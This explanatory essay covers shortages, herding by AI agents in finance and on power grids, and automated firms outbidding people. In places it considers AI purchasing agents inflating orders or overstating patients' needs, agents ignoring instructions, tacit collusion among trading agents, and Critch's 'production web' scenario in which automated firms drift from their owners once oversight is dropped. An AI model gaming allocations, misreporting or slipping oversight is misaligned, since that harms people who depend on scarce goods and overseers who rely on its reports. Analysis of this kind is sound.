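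These measures reduced fluid use by an average of 40%. Demand for IV fluids responds little to price, but doctors could reduce it quickly when they had another reason to. Hospitals had been giving IV fluids to many patients who could drink. The title of a study in children's intensive care, *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use*, suggests that there was less room to cut among the sickest patients.

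About half the hospitals had a backup supplier. Most of those got some extra fluid from it, but none got enough to end their shortage. Four of the 17 hospitals still had problems in March 2025, more than five months after the storm.

The other case developed much faster. On 5 June 2025, United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American grocery distributor, found intruders in its computer network. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company shut down its systems and limited shipments, and some shops ran out of bread and ice cream. A photograph in Fortune (2025) shows empty shelves at a Whole Foods shop in New York five days after the discovery.

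UNFI is the main supplier for Whole Foods and distributes about 250,000 products to more than 30,000 locations, according to The Record. After a cyberattack, its staff had to process orders by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a business update on 16 July, its chief executive said operations were "back to normal" (Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025)).

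A storm caused the first shortage and criminals caused the second, and no AI agent caused either. None of these accounts reports whether hospitals or shops inflated their orders. But the two cases show how long buyers' stocks can last. Hospitals had days or weeks of fluids, while some shops had less than a week of bread.

The UNFI case also shows that a failure in ordering can empty shelves even when food is available, since the reports don't suggest that the United States was short of bread. If a distributor had to switch off a faulty purchasing agent, its shops could also have empty shelves until staff took over the ordering. Many shoppers could go to another shop, but people in a town with only one grocery would depend on ordering being restored within days.

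### What each remedy costs

The easiest way to discourage inflated orders is to allocate scarce goods according to past purchases instead of current orders. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard have used versions of this rule, and it was part of Baxter's allocation rule. Suppliers already have the records they need, and an ordering agent gains nothing by inflating today's order.

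The rule's drawback is that past purchases may not match current need. Suppose hospitals A and B still need 60 units each, but last year A bought 80 and B bought 40, perhaps because B had fewer patients then or wasted less. A now gets 67 of the 100 units and B gets 33, the same split as when A doubled its order in the earlier example. A newly opened hospital would get nothing. The rule may also explain why backup suppliers helped so little, since a hospital that rarely buys from a supplier has almost no purchase record there.

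An agent that plans far enough ahead could learn to buy more when there is no shortage, to improve its purchase record. This is less attractive than inflating an order, because the hospital has to pay for and store real goods. A supplier can reduce the incentive further by basing shares on several years of purchases, but the longer the period, the less the shares reflect current needs.

Suppliers can also limit how much buyers change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe contracts in which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and must then accept the final figure. A hospital that first forecast 60 units could order at most about 90. This limit would prevent an order for 3,460, but if A ordered 90 and B stayed at 60, A could still get its full 60 units and leave B with 40. The limit also blocks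 increases that hospitals really need, such as those in an epidemic, so a contract for medicine would need an emergency exception, which would give purchasing agents a reason to claim emergencies.

Sharing stock data works best when buyers fear a shortage that does not exist, because they have less reason to hoard if they can see that the supplier has plenty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle who should go without in a real shortage, and they do not explain why retailers would share data that they regard as their own property. A ruthless seller can also use the same data to find out which hospital is desperate.

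The evidence on whether shared supply-chain data helps AI agents is mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, all the models ordered more steadily when they could see the stock and unfilled orders of the whole chain. Long and colleagues found that data on stock and goods in transit gave their agents little benefit and often made orders swing more, while data on current customer demand helped. The studies used different demand patterns and models, so a company would have to test its own agents before relying on shared data.

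Reserves give people time to respond. In Sanabria's model, if a shortage lasts, reserves determine when a buyer runs out, but not whether it does. The extra time is still very valuable, especially when doctors use it to reduce demand. Suppose a hospital's deliveries fall by 60%, the damaged factory's share of national supply. If the hospital's use stays the same, a ten-day reserve covers 60% of each day's use and lasts about 17 days. If doctors cut use by 40%, the reserve covers only 20% of normal use and lasts 50 days. With the same cut, a 30-day reserve would last 150 days.

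That protection takes money and storage space every year, and fluids eventually expire. It helps only in a disaster, which is why one specialist interviewed by Gorgens and colleagues complained about hospitals' "just in time purchasing". A purchasing agent set to minimise costs would probably run the reserve down too, unless its software blocks any order plan that would take stock below a minimum. Hospitals also have to build reserves before a shortage, because filling them during one has the same effect on other hospitals as order inflation.

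Even a well-designed sharing rule based on purchases does not account for how ill the patients are. Prioritizing by clinical need can correct this if a purchasing agent cannot override the priority. For example, the agent might be allowed to order fluids and move them between wards, while only a pharmacist or doctor can release a quantity reserved for shock and sepsis. This limit should be set in the agent's account permissions, because an agent may misread or ignore a written instruction.

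People also ignore instructions. One respondent in the fluid survey said that staff often ignored electronic record alerts, especially in intensive care. Storing fluids centrally in the pharmacy gave hospitals more control, but another specialist said that it delayed giving them to patients who needed them. Doctors also had to spend time deciding who could go without fluids, and some worried about giving too little to patients with sepsis.

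Deciding which hospitals get priority is harder, because the supplier has to rely on what each hospital reports about its patients. An agent that can no longer gain by inflating an order might still gain by overstating how many patients are critically ill. Independent doctors could check these reports, but that takes time.

A supplier could limit this problem by allocating only part of its stock by clinical need. In the two-hospital example, it might divide 90 units according to past purchases and hold back 10 for urgent cases. If both hospitals had bought the same amount in the past, each would receive 45 units immediately, and the one with more critically ill patients could receive up to 55 in total. A false claim could gain a hospital at most 10 units, but those units would stay in a warehouse while doctors checked the claims, even though both hospitals were short.

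## Many agents acting at once in finance and on the power grid

*Correlated behaviour* is many agents doing the same thing at the same time because they share a model, data or a signal. Each agent may be acting sensibly. When two hospitals both double their orders for a drug, neither gets more of it, but the supplier sees twice the demand. Similarly, a customer who hears that her bank is in trouble has a good reason to move her savings, but the bank may fail if a million others do the same.

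Correlated behaviour can look like collusion because separate companies move in step in both cases, but only colluders benefit from moving in step. Each member of a cartel earns more because the others keep their prices up, and reinforcement-learning traders that collude by holding back their orders gain in the same way. A trader who sells in a crash, however, would get a better price if everybody else held on. Agents that merely act alike would do better if something spread out their actions, so a remedy doesn't have to overcome an incentive to keep acting alike.

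Several companies may build their agents on the same model, so a flaw in it can lead them all to make the same mistake. Agents built on different models may still read the same data, so one wrong figure in a popular price feed can mislead them all. Agents that share neither can still react to the same signal, such as an electricity tariff that drops at midnight. Michael Barr, a governor of the United States Federal Reserve, raised concerns about shared models and data in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he described traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Buying from another vendor would help with shared models, but it would not keep agents from reacting to the same tariff at once.

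Acting alike is often harmless and sometimes useful. If a drought ruins a harvest, for example, the price of grain should rise everywhere. It is dangerous when everyone wants something that the market cannot supply quickly enough, such as cash from a bank or buyers in a crash.

### How selling causes more selling

Borrowed money can force investors to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100 million euros, bought with 90 million of borrowed money and 10 million of its own, and its lenders let it hold shares worth at most ten times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth 99 million, and only 9 million of that is the fund's own. The fund may then hold at most 90 million euros' worth of shares, so it must sell 9 million euros' worth.

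Those sales lower the price again, and other funds reach their limits. If every fall of 1% causes forced sales that lower the price by a further *m* times 1%, then

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − m).

Suppose ten funds each contribute 0.09 to m. If all ten react, m is 0.9 and a fall of 1% grows to 10%. If only five react, m is 0.45 and the fall stops at about 1.8%. Halving the number of funds that react makes the crash less than a fifth as large, so it matters a lot whether agents react differently from one another. If m reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and the price keeps falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell or buyers with cash step in.

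Barr's colleague Cook (2025), in *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, described a market where this could happen. Hedge funds held 10.3% of US government debt in early 2025, up from 4.6% four years earlier. Most of their positions are bets on small price differences between related securities, funded by large short-term loans. A sudden *margin call*, a demand for more cash as security, can force them to sell. Cook said such forced sales are rare. When markets became volatile in April 2025, funds abandoned one type of trade but kept others, partly because short-term lending stayed orderly.

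### Two crashes that lasted minutes

On 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to investigators from the two American market regulators, fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

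At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The programs could react in the same way without sharing a model or an owner because they responded to the same signal, trading volume. High volume usually means that buyers are plentiful, but that afternoon it did not. Correlated reactions may not fully explain the crash, though. American authorities later accused a London trader of contributing to it with orders he never meant to fill, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation.

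The pound lost about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few people trade it, and recovered most of that within minutes. An inquiry by central bankers found no single cause. Banks that had sold options on the pound contributed, because they had to sell more pounds as it fell to limit their losses. The futures exchange in Chicago also contributed when it paused trading as a safeguard. Some firms relied on its prices as a reference, and when they lost them, they all stopped quoting prices elsewhere at once.

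The programs in both crashes mostly followed fixed rules, so they were not AI agents. The crashes show that software can produce this feedback without intelligence or bad intent. They do not show that more capable software would make it worse. Neither crash cut anyone off from food or power, because prices recovered before most people noticed.

### A simulated run on a sound fund

In May 2026, the European Central Bank published an experiment on how AI investors behave when they might all want their money back at once. The views in it are the researchers' own, not the bank's. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could choose between taking their money out early and staying. An investor who left received 1. To pay that, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, because it had to sell them quickly and at a discount. The investors who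 stayed bore the loss:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of investors who leave. At θ = 0.6, the right choice depends on what the others do:

| Others who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

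If θ is below 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if all the others leave. In between, a run can start simply because everyone expects one.

One set of investors consisted of Q-learning programs, which started with no knowledge and learned over 500,000 rounds. When the payoffs were certain, they coordinated perfectly, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

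The researchers then introduced a risk of default. A fund with θ = 0.8 now had an 80% chance of paying the full rate of return to those who stayed and otherwise paid them nothing, so the average payoff was unchanged. The learning programs nevertheless began to withdraw from funds they should have stayed in, up to a θ of roughly 0.85.

The reason lies in how they learn. After every round, a program updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

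new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

If nobody leaves, staying in the fund with θ = 0.8 is worth 1.6 on average. A default pays zero, so it cuts the program's estimate from 1.6 to 1.44. Five defaults in a row cut it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from leaving. The probability of five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, but over thousands of rounds it will almost certainly happen. The program then starts leaving and tries staying too rarely to correct its estimate, much like the trading programs that gave up large orders. Anand and colleagues call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided all stoves, even cold ones.

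Above 0.77, fear that the others will leave cannot justify leaving, so each program that leaves is making its own mistake, and the run is not quite a panic. The programs make this mistake together because they all learn in the same way and the same defaults hit all of them. When the researchers let a defaulting fund repay 0.75 instead of nothing, there were no runs on sound funds within the period studied. A lower learning rate only delayed the run.

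The other investors were 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1, each of which read the rules and decided once. The risk of default hardly affected their decisions, because they compared average payoffs correctly. But in the middle range they split, even though all 30 had read the same text. Some reasoned that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while others prepared for the worst. They withdrew from sound funds far less than the learning programs did, but it was harder to predict how many would leave a weaker fund.

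In one version, each investor received only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, and both groups behaved differently. The language models all reasoned the same way, leaving if their estimate was below a certain threshold, and 16 left and 14 stayed when θ was 0.55. The learning programs also split instead of all moving together, which prevented a complete run, but when the estimates were less accurate, more of the programs left than theory predicts.

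A real fund manager would not let a program lose money in hundreds of thousands of funds before trusting it, and could train it in ways that keep it experimenting. The experiment also used only one language model, with three repetitions, and never mixed the two kinds of investor. The wording mattered too, since fewer of the language-model investors chose the equivalent of leaving when the researchers removed all mention of funds and shares. We can therefore learn little about real funds from the numbers. The experiment is more useful for showing that a supervisor needs to know what kind of AI investors use, because a measure that steadies one kind may do little for another.

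### Bank runs in minutes

Central bankers now treat AI agents acting alike as a risk to prepare for, although there seems to be no known case in which agents caused a crash or a bank run. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly and that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. In April, it disputed a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

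Barr had already warned of herding in February 2025, according to *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped* (Fitzgerald, 2025). In Milan he also warned of bank runs. Banks lend out most of what customers deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once, and until now customers have had to order each transfer themselves. *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (Infobae, 2026) reports his concern that an agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or a regulator could step in.

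People with phones can already cause a bank run in hours. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank failed the next day. Agents would remove the remaining delay, in which customers read the news, hesitate and log in. They might also move money when nothing is wrong. Most people don't switch banks for a slightly higher interest rate, and banks rely on that. Agents that switch for an extra tenth of a percentage point would make deposits less stable.

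Deposit insurance reduces the danger, because a customer whose savings are fully insured has little reason to run. Whether an agent takes that into account depends on its instructions, and moving the money takes it almost no effort. Another of Barr's proposals, that banks verify the customer's consent for each action, would help more directly. His main reason for it is that large banks already report agents trying to use accounts without proof that the customer agreed. If a person had to approve every transfer, the old delay would return, along with much of the work the agent was supposed to save. A different proposal, in Banking Dive, would let the Federal Reserve see in real time, even at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, which assets a bank can pledge for an emergency loan.

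CNA reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report named AI as a risk to the financial system. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings. The survey is therefore evidence that people in finance are nervous about AI, but not that they expect agents to herd.

### Will agents really act alike?

Traders have good reason to differ from one another, because someone who buys while everyone else is selling can make a lot of money. That buying also slows the fall in prices. Cook cites studies in which fast traders acting alike helped prices reflect new information without making them more volatile, and others in which arbitrage removed price differences between markets. She also cites studies that found the opposite, so the effect of acting alike varies. Arbitrage works in a crash only if the arbitrageur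 has cash and is willing to hold what it buys. In the 2010 crash, the fast programs bought contracts but resold them within seconds.

An experiment by Federal Reserve economists, which Cook also describes, found that AI agents herded less than human traders, where herding meant ignoring one's own information and imitating others. This suggests that agents are less likely to copy a panic. However, two agents that read the same data with the same model can sell at the same moment without imitating each other, and the experiment did not test whether agents would start a panic this way.

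The fund experiment is probably the best evidence that agents differ, since even identical copies of a language model disagreed. But disagreement among investors does not necessarily make a fund safer, because a fund that cannot tell whether a few of them or most of them will leave has to keep more cash in reserve.

Exchanges also limit what software traders may use. According to Cook, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange reminded its members in 2025 that they must be able to explain and reproduce every decision their algorithms make there. That standard would be hard to meet with a language model that gives different answers to the same text. As long as exchanges enforce it, sudden correlated trading is more likely to come from older software, or from people who have all asked similar models for advice.

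### From a cash squeeze to a power shortage

A market crash affects the supply of essentials only if it stops somebody from paying for them. Cook described an example from her time teaching in Michigan. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money market fund lost so much that it could no longer repay investors in full. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, which then stopped buying the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on. With fewer loans available, car sales collapsed and unemployment in Michigan rose above 14%, although no one involved wanted to harm car workers.

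Europe's energy companies came close to a similar chain in 2022. A power producer often sells its output a year ahead to secure a price, and the exchange demands cash if the market price then rises. Suppose a producer has sold a million MWh at 100 euros and the market price rises to 500. It must immediately hand over 400 euros per MWh, or 400 million euros in total. It will get the money back when it delivers the power and sells it at 500, but it may run out of cash months before then.

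If the producer cannot pay, the exchange's clearing house closes its contracts by buying them back, which can push the price up further. Every other producer with similar contracts then owes more. The feedback is the same as in a share crash, except that buying pushes prices up instead of selling pushing them down.

In late August 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries, the European gas price rose above 300 euros per MWh, compared with about 20 before the crisis, and power prices rose too. The Norwegian energy company Equinor estimated that margin calls on the sector came to at least 1.5 trillion euros, though nobody had a complete count. In early September, Sweden offered its power companies guarantees of up to 250 billion kronor, and Finland set aside 10 billion euros. Finland also agreed to lend the power company Fortum 2.35 billion euros. The European Union later temporarily let energy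 companies meet margin calls with bank guarantees instead of cash in more cases.

The gas shortage caused most of the price rise, not the traders' behaviour, and no AI agent was to blame. The margin rules acted as the shared signal, because they made every producer with such contracts need cash in the same week. Power kept flowing, largely because governments could lend quickly enough to keep companies from going bankrupt.

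A producer that runs out of cash may be unable to buy fuel for a working power station, because suppliers that doubt they will be paid may ask for money in advance. Financial trouble therefore reaches the power supply through the loss of credit, usually over days or weeks. AI agents could shorten that time if producers let them manage their contracts. An agent instructed to protect the company's cash might buy back its contracts at the first sharp rise in price. If twenty companies' agents did so in the same minute, they would push the price higher and prompt more buying before any minister knew about it. This scenario is based on the 2022 mechanism, and nobody has observed it.

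### Half a million chargers

On the power grid, there is much less time to respond. Supply has to match demand every second, and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply. European rules require the continental grid's fastest reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW, roughly the loss of two very large nuclear reactors. Power stations and batteries have to deliver this reserve in full within 30 seconds.

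An ordinary home charger for an electric car draws about 7 kilowatts (kW). If 500,000 of them start at once, they add

500,000 × 7 kW = 3,500 MW,

which is 500 MW more than the reserve can cover. The European Union has millions of electric cars, so this is a fairly small share of them. The chargers would not need to communicate or run the same software. If each one waits for the cheapest hour, and the cheap tariff starts at midnight, midnight is when they start.

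Exceeding the reserve does not automatically cause a blackout. The heavy spinning parts of power stations slow the fall in frequency, many motors draw a little less power as the frequency drops, and grids start disconnecting customers only at a much lower frequency. But for a few minutes, the grid would have no reserve left if a power station failed. Real chargers would also not all start in the same second, because they belong to different companies and many drivers plug in and charge straight away.

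A weaker version of this problem occurs every day. Power stations change their output on the hour because the market sells electricity in blocks of time, and these changes make the frequency of the European grid fluctuate noticeably. On the evening of 10 January 2019, one of these fluctuations coincided with a faulty measurement between Germany and Austria, and the frequency fell to about 49.8 hertz, nearly exhausting the reserve.

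Germany also found a shared setting that could have affected far more power. From the mid-2000s, its rules required small solar installations to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which made sense when there were few of them. By about 2011, the installations with that setting could produce several times 3,000 MW on a sunny day, and all of it might have been lost at the same moment. No blackout had happened, and the installations had complied with the rules, but in 2012 the government ordered a refit of about 300,000 of them so that they would switch off at different frequencies.

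More capable agents could make a price signal less stable. Suppose that an agent schedules charging for each electric car, and that power costs 20 euros per MWh at two in the morning and 25 at three. Every agent chooses two o'clock, and the extra demand raises that hour's price to 60. If the agents plan by the previous night's prices, they all choose three o'clock the next night, and the peak moves to that hour. Each driver pays more than if the others had charged at a different time. An agent that predicts what other agents will do might avoid the peak, but if all of them make the same prediction, they will all move to the same new hour.

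*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), by Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS in Berlin, explores how such patterns might arise on a future grid run largely by AI. In its scenario, trading agents herd and make energy prices swing, and may also collude tacitly or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. In another pattern, agents of different kinds make the market chaotic, so the scenario does not treat variety among agents as a cure. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and it identifies what could go wrong without measuring how likely any of it is.

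### Spreading the load

Engineers can prevent devices from all starting at once by making each one wait for a random time. Since 2022, Great Britain has required new home chargers to delay their response to a schedule or price signal by up to ten minutes. If the 500,000 chargers start evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 350 MW a minute. After 30 seconds, when the fastest reserve must be fully available, they have added 175 MW, compared with 3,500 MW if they had all started together. Each driver loses at most ten minutes of an overnight charge.

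Random delays work so well on the power grid because waiting does almost no harm. They are much harder to use in finance, where the last customer to leave a failing bank may lose money, so every agent has a reason to skip the delay. Banks would need to enforce any rule that made customers' agents wait a random time before moving deposits.

A random delay also leaves total demand unchanged. After ten minutes, the chargers still need 3,500 MW, and slower power stations must supply it. They can do so if the grid operator expects the increase. Predicting it is fairly easy when a tariff changes at the same time every night, but harder when agents react to changing prices. One solution is to let the agents bid in the power auction itself. Each would state how much power it needs by morning and what it is willing to pay, and the auction would spread the charging across the night and then set the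 prices.

Even that may not prevent an overload on a single street. If 40 homes share a transformer built for 200 kW and each charges a car at 7 kW, together they draw 280 kW, even if the chargers start gradually and power is cheap nationally. The local network company then has to stagger some of the charging or install a larger transformer. To do so, it needs to know how many chargers each transformer supplies, which a national price does not show.

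## Automated firms competing with people for power, water and land

Staggered charging works because every car still has a full battery by morning. It does little good if a new buyer wants the same power around the clock and can pay more for it. *Outbidding* is when people lose an essential good because others pay more for it, without anyone lying, colluding or breaking a rule. An outbidder only has to buy, so it doesn't need the market power that a pivotal power plant uses to raise the price by withholding supply.

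During the 2022 gas crisis, European companies paid record prices for shiploads of liquefied gas. Bangladesh could no longer afford to buy on the open market, so it stopped in July and introduced scheduled power cuts. The European companies needed the gas too, and they did not have to break any rules to get it.

People who lose a resource to a higher bidder can sometimes still get what it produces by paying more for it. Suppose a hectare yields 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for 200 euros a tonne, and the farmer can afford a rent of 400 euros. A firm that wants the field for solar panels offers 2,500. To match that, the farmer needs another 2,100 euros, or about 263 a tonne, so wheat has to sell for about 463 euros a tonne. Fields will go to solar panels until wheat is scarce enough to reach that price. Someone who eats 200 kg a year then pays 93 euros for it instead of 40. Most Europeans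 could pay the extra 53 euros, and their spending would keep enough land under wheat to supply them, but a person who lives on 700 euros a year might have to eat less.

AI could therefore make outbidding worse in two ways. Automated firms could become rich enough to offer far more for land, water and power, or people could lose the income they now use to pay for them.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about the first possibility. The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software improves until it can run departments and then whole companies, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind.

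Automated firms then start to prefer one another as trading partners, because they deal faster with each other than with firms run by people. The difference in speed is plausible, since two agents could get through 20 rounds of haggling in under a minute, while a purchasing department that takes two days over each answer would need 40 days. But a slow supplier with a much lower price would still get orders.

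Next, the firms form a *production web*, a network that needs no human input. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities supply one another and a new kind of factory that can build almost anything with robots. They replace their remaining workers and pay them generously to leave. This premise requires far more than the one about speed, because the network would still depend on people if even one part could only be made or repaired by them. No such network exists today, and even the agent-run shop in San Francisco needs two human employees.

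Critch's third premise is that the owners can't agree to slow things down, though they could still do so if they acted together. Each board of directors would prefer a more careful pace if everyone adopted it, but a board that slows down alone loses business. Governments face the same choice, and in one version of the story, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence. Competition law is another obstacle because it normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

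Critch calls this kind of pressure a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it leads to much the same result whoever takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. His story ends the same way whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, and it would be better to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

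The last premise is that people need farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but the machines do not. The network therefore has no reason of its own to preserve these resources, and it uses them up or ruins them until people can no longer survive.

This ending combines two different problems. Land usually has an owner, and often someone holds the rights to water too, so a firm has to buy them, and people lose them when they are outbid. Nobody owns the air, so a firm can pollute it without paying anyone. Giving people more money would not prevent that, but a limit on emissions might. Oxygen is also the least convincing of Critch's examples, because burning all the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

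Critch also explains why nobody intervenes in time. For years the web sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so harm to consumers is hard to prove in court. Regulators lose track of the firms' dealings once the firms pay one another in digital currencies. By the time people see the danger, they rely on the web for their basic needs and cannot switch it off. In the fastest version, this takes about two years, during which automated organisations win people over with free houses and food.

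This story is now standard in AI safety. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes it as one of only two forecasting scenarios.

### Would a firm stop serving its owners?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments under Critch's post why any company would pursue production for its own sake. Shareholders want a return, and he could not see how that aim would be lost if every system in the company worked for them. People already produce and reinvest a great deal, and most of it eventually turns into things that people want. He also asked why an automated chief executive that served its owners would not tell the board where things were heading. If food ran desperately short, such a system should work as hard to secure food as it does to build factories.

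Critch replied that the boards would give up oversight themselves. At first, the board regularly meets the automated chief executive and corrects it. Then the board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the software to carry on without the meetings. The software may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board accepts the risk.

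Christiano saw this as an ordinary failure of AI design. In his view, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting further from what they want is *misaligned*, and engineers should fix that directly. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. His arithmetic applies to a chain of a million decisions that each lose a little of the owner's intention, with nobody correcting the result. It would not apply if the board met every year and could reverse decisions.

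Companies' willingness to run such a check therefore depends largely on how much work it takes, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a company can run one every quarter and lose hardly any business. Boards will be much more tempted to skip a check that takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system. Nobody can yet measure how much work a check would take for software that runs a large company.

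Christiano also argued that looking after people costs too little to determine who wins. He estimated that if one person saves only 95% and others save 99% on average, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold, which still leaves them about 5,000 times richer than at the start. The argument is strong for goods that a bigger economy can make more of, but weaker for farmland, because the amount of land hardly grows and someone whose share of all wealth has halved may be able to buy only half as much of it.

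Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought governments would step in. He argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them. Critch still put the chance that such a race ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more. This was his personal judgement, and no data in the discussion supports a particular number.

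Christiano's argument is the stronger one about the owners, at least if checks are cheap. But a company that serves its shareholders faithfully can still outbid everyone else for power, water and land, and most people in the world own few or no shares.

### When people have less to spend

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose out even if every company acts in its owners' interests. It argues that the economy provides for people mainly because they have money to spend, and most have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI can do nearly all the work more cheaply, most of that labour income could disappear.

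Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60. It then grows tenfold to 1,000, but labour's share drops to 6%, so workers still earn 60. They can buy as many clothes as before, or more if automation has made clothes cheaper. But if land rents have grown as fast as the economy, their 60 now rents only a tenth as much land.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets could stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. The researchers expect prices to rise first and some necessities to become effectively unavailable later.

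A supply chain can fail in this way even if nobody else wants the goods. If refrigerated storage for a medicine costs 10 million euros a year and a million patients share the cost, each pays 10 euros. If only 100,000 of them can still afford the medicine, each has to pay 100 euros, and some of them will stop buying it too.

Economists debated a version of this argument long before today's AI. Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which tractors and lorries had replaced. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, and farmers found other uses for the land that had fed the animals. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee answered in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote.

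The example above shows what voters might achieve through taxes. The owners of capital receive 940 of the 1,000, so a 6% tax on their income would raise about 56, enough to almost double workers' income. That would keep people fed unless food had become much more expensive. Restoring workers' old 60% share, and with it their old ability to compete for land, would take a tax of about 57%. A rich society could therefore prevent hunger without preserving people's influence, which would cost much more.

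Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep protecting people, because a state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil-producing countries offer evidence on both sides. Several governments that depend on oil revenue hold no free elections, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has saved much of the money in a public fund. Countries that already have strong democratic institutions may therefore be more likely to keep protecting their citizens.

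People without jobs in the automated economy would need land, water and power to work for one another, for example by growing food or repairing houses. Automated firms may already have bought those resources.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres are new, wealthy buyers of electricity, which every household needs, so they allow a partial test of these ideas. The best-documented case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Besides markets for electricity itself, PJM holds *capacity auctions*, in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. According to the *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), PJM tries to buy a target level of reserves at the lowest cost. Electricity suppliers share the bill and pass it on to their customers.

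PJM's capacity price has risen from $28.92 per MW per day to $325, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The table shows recent prices beside the data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts. The demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the PJM grid's independent market monitor.

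| Year of delivery, from June | Price per MW per day | Data centres in the peak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $270 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329 (price cap) | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333 (price cap) | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325 (price cap) | 21,470 MW |

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, in July 2026, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of all charges. Data centres will pay some of this themselves. At $325 per MW per day, their 21,470 MW would cost about $2.5 billion a year, leaving very roughly $3.8 billion of the $6.3 billion for everyone else to pay. PJM (2026) says the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price.

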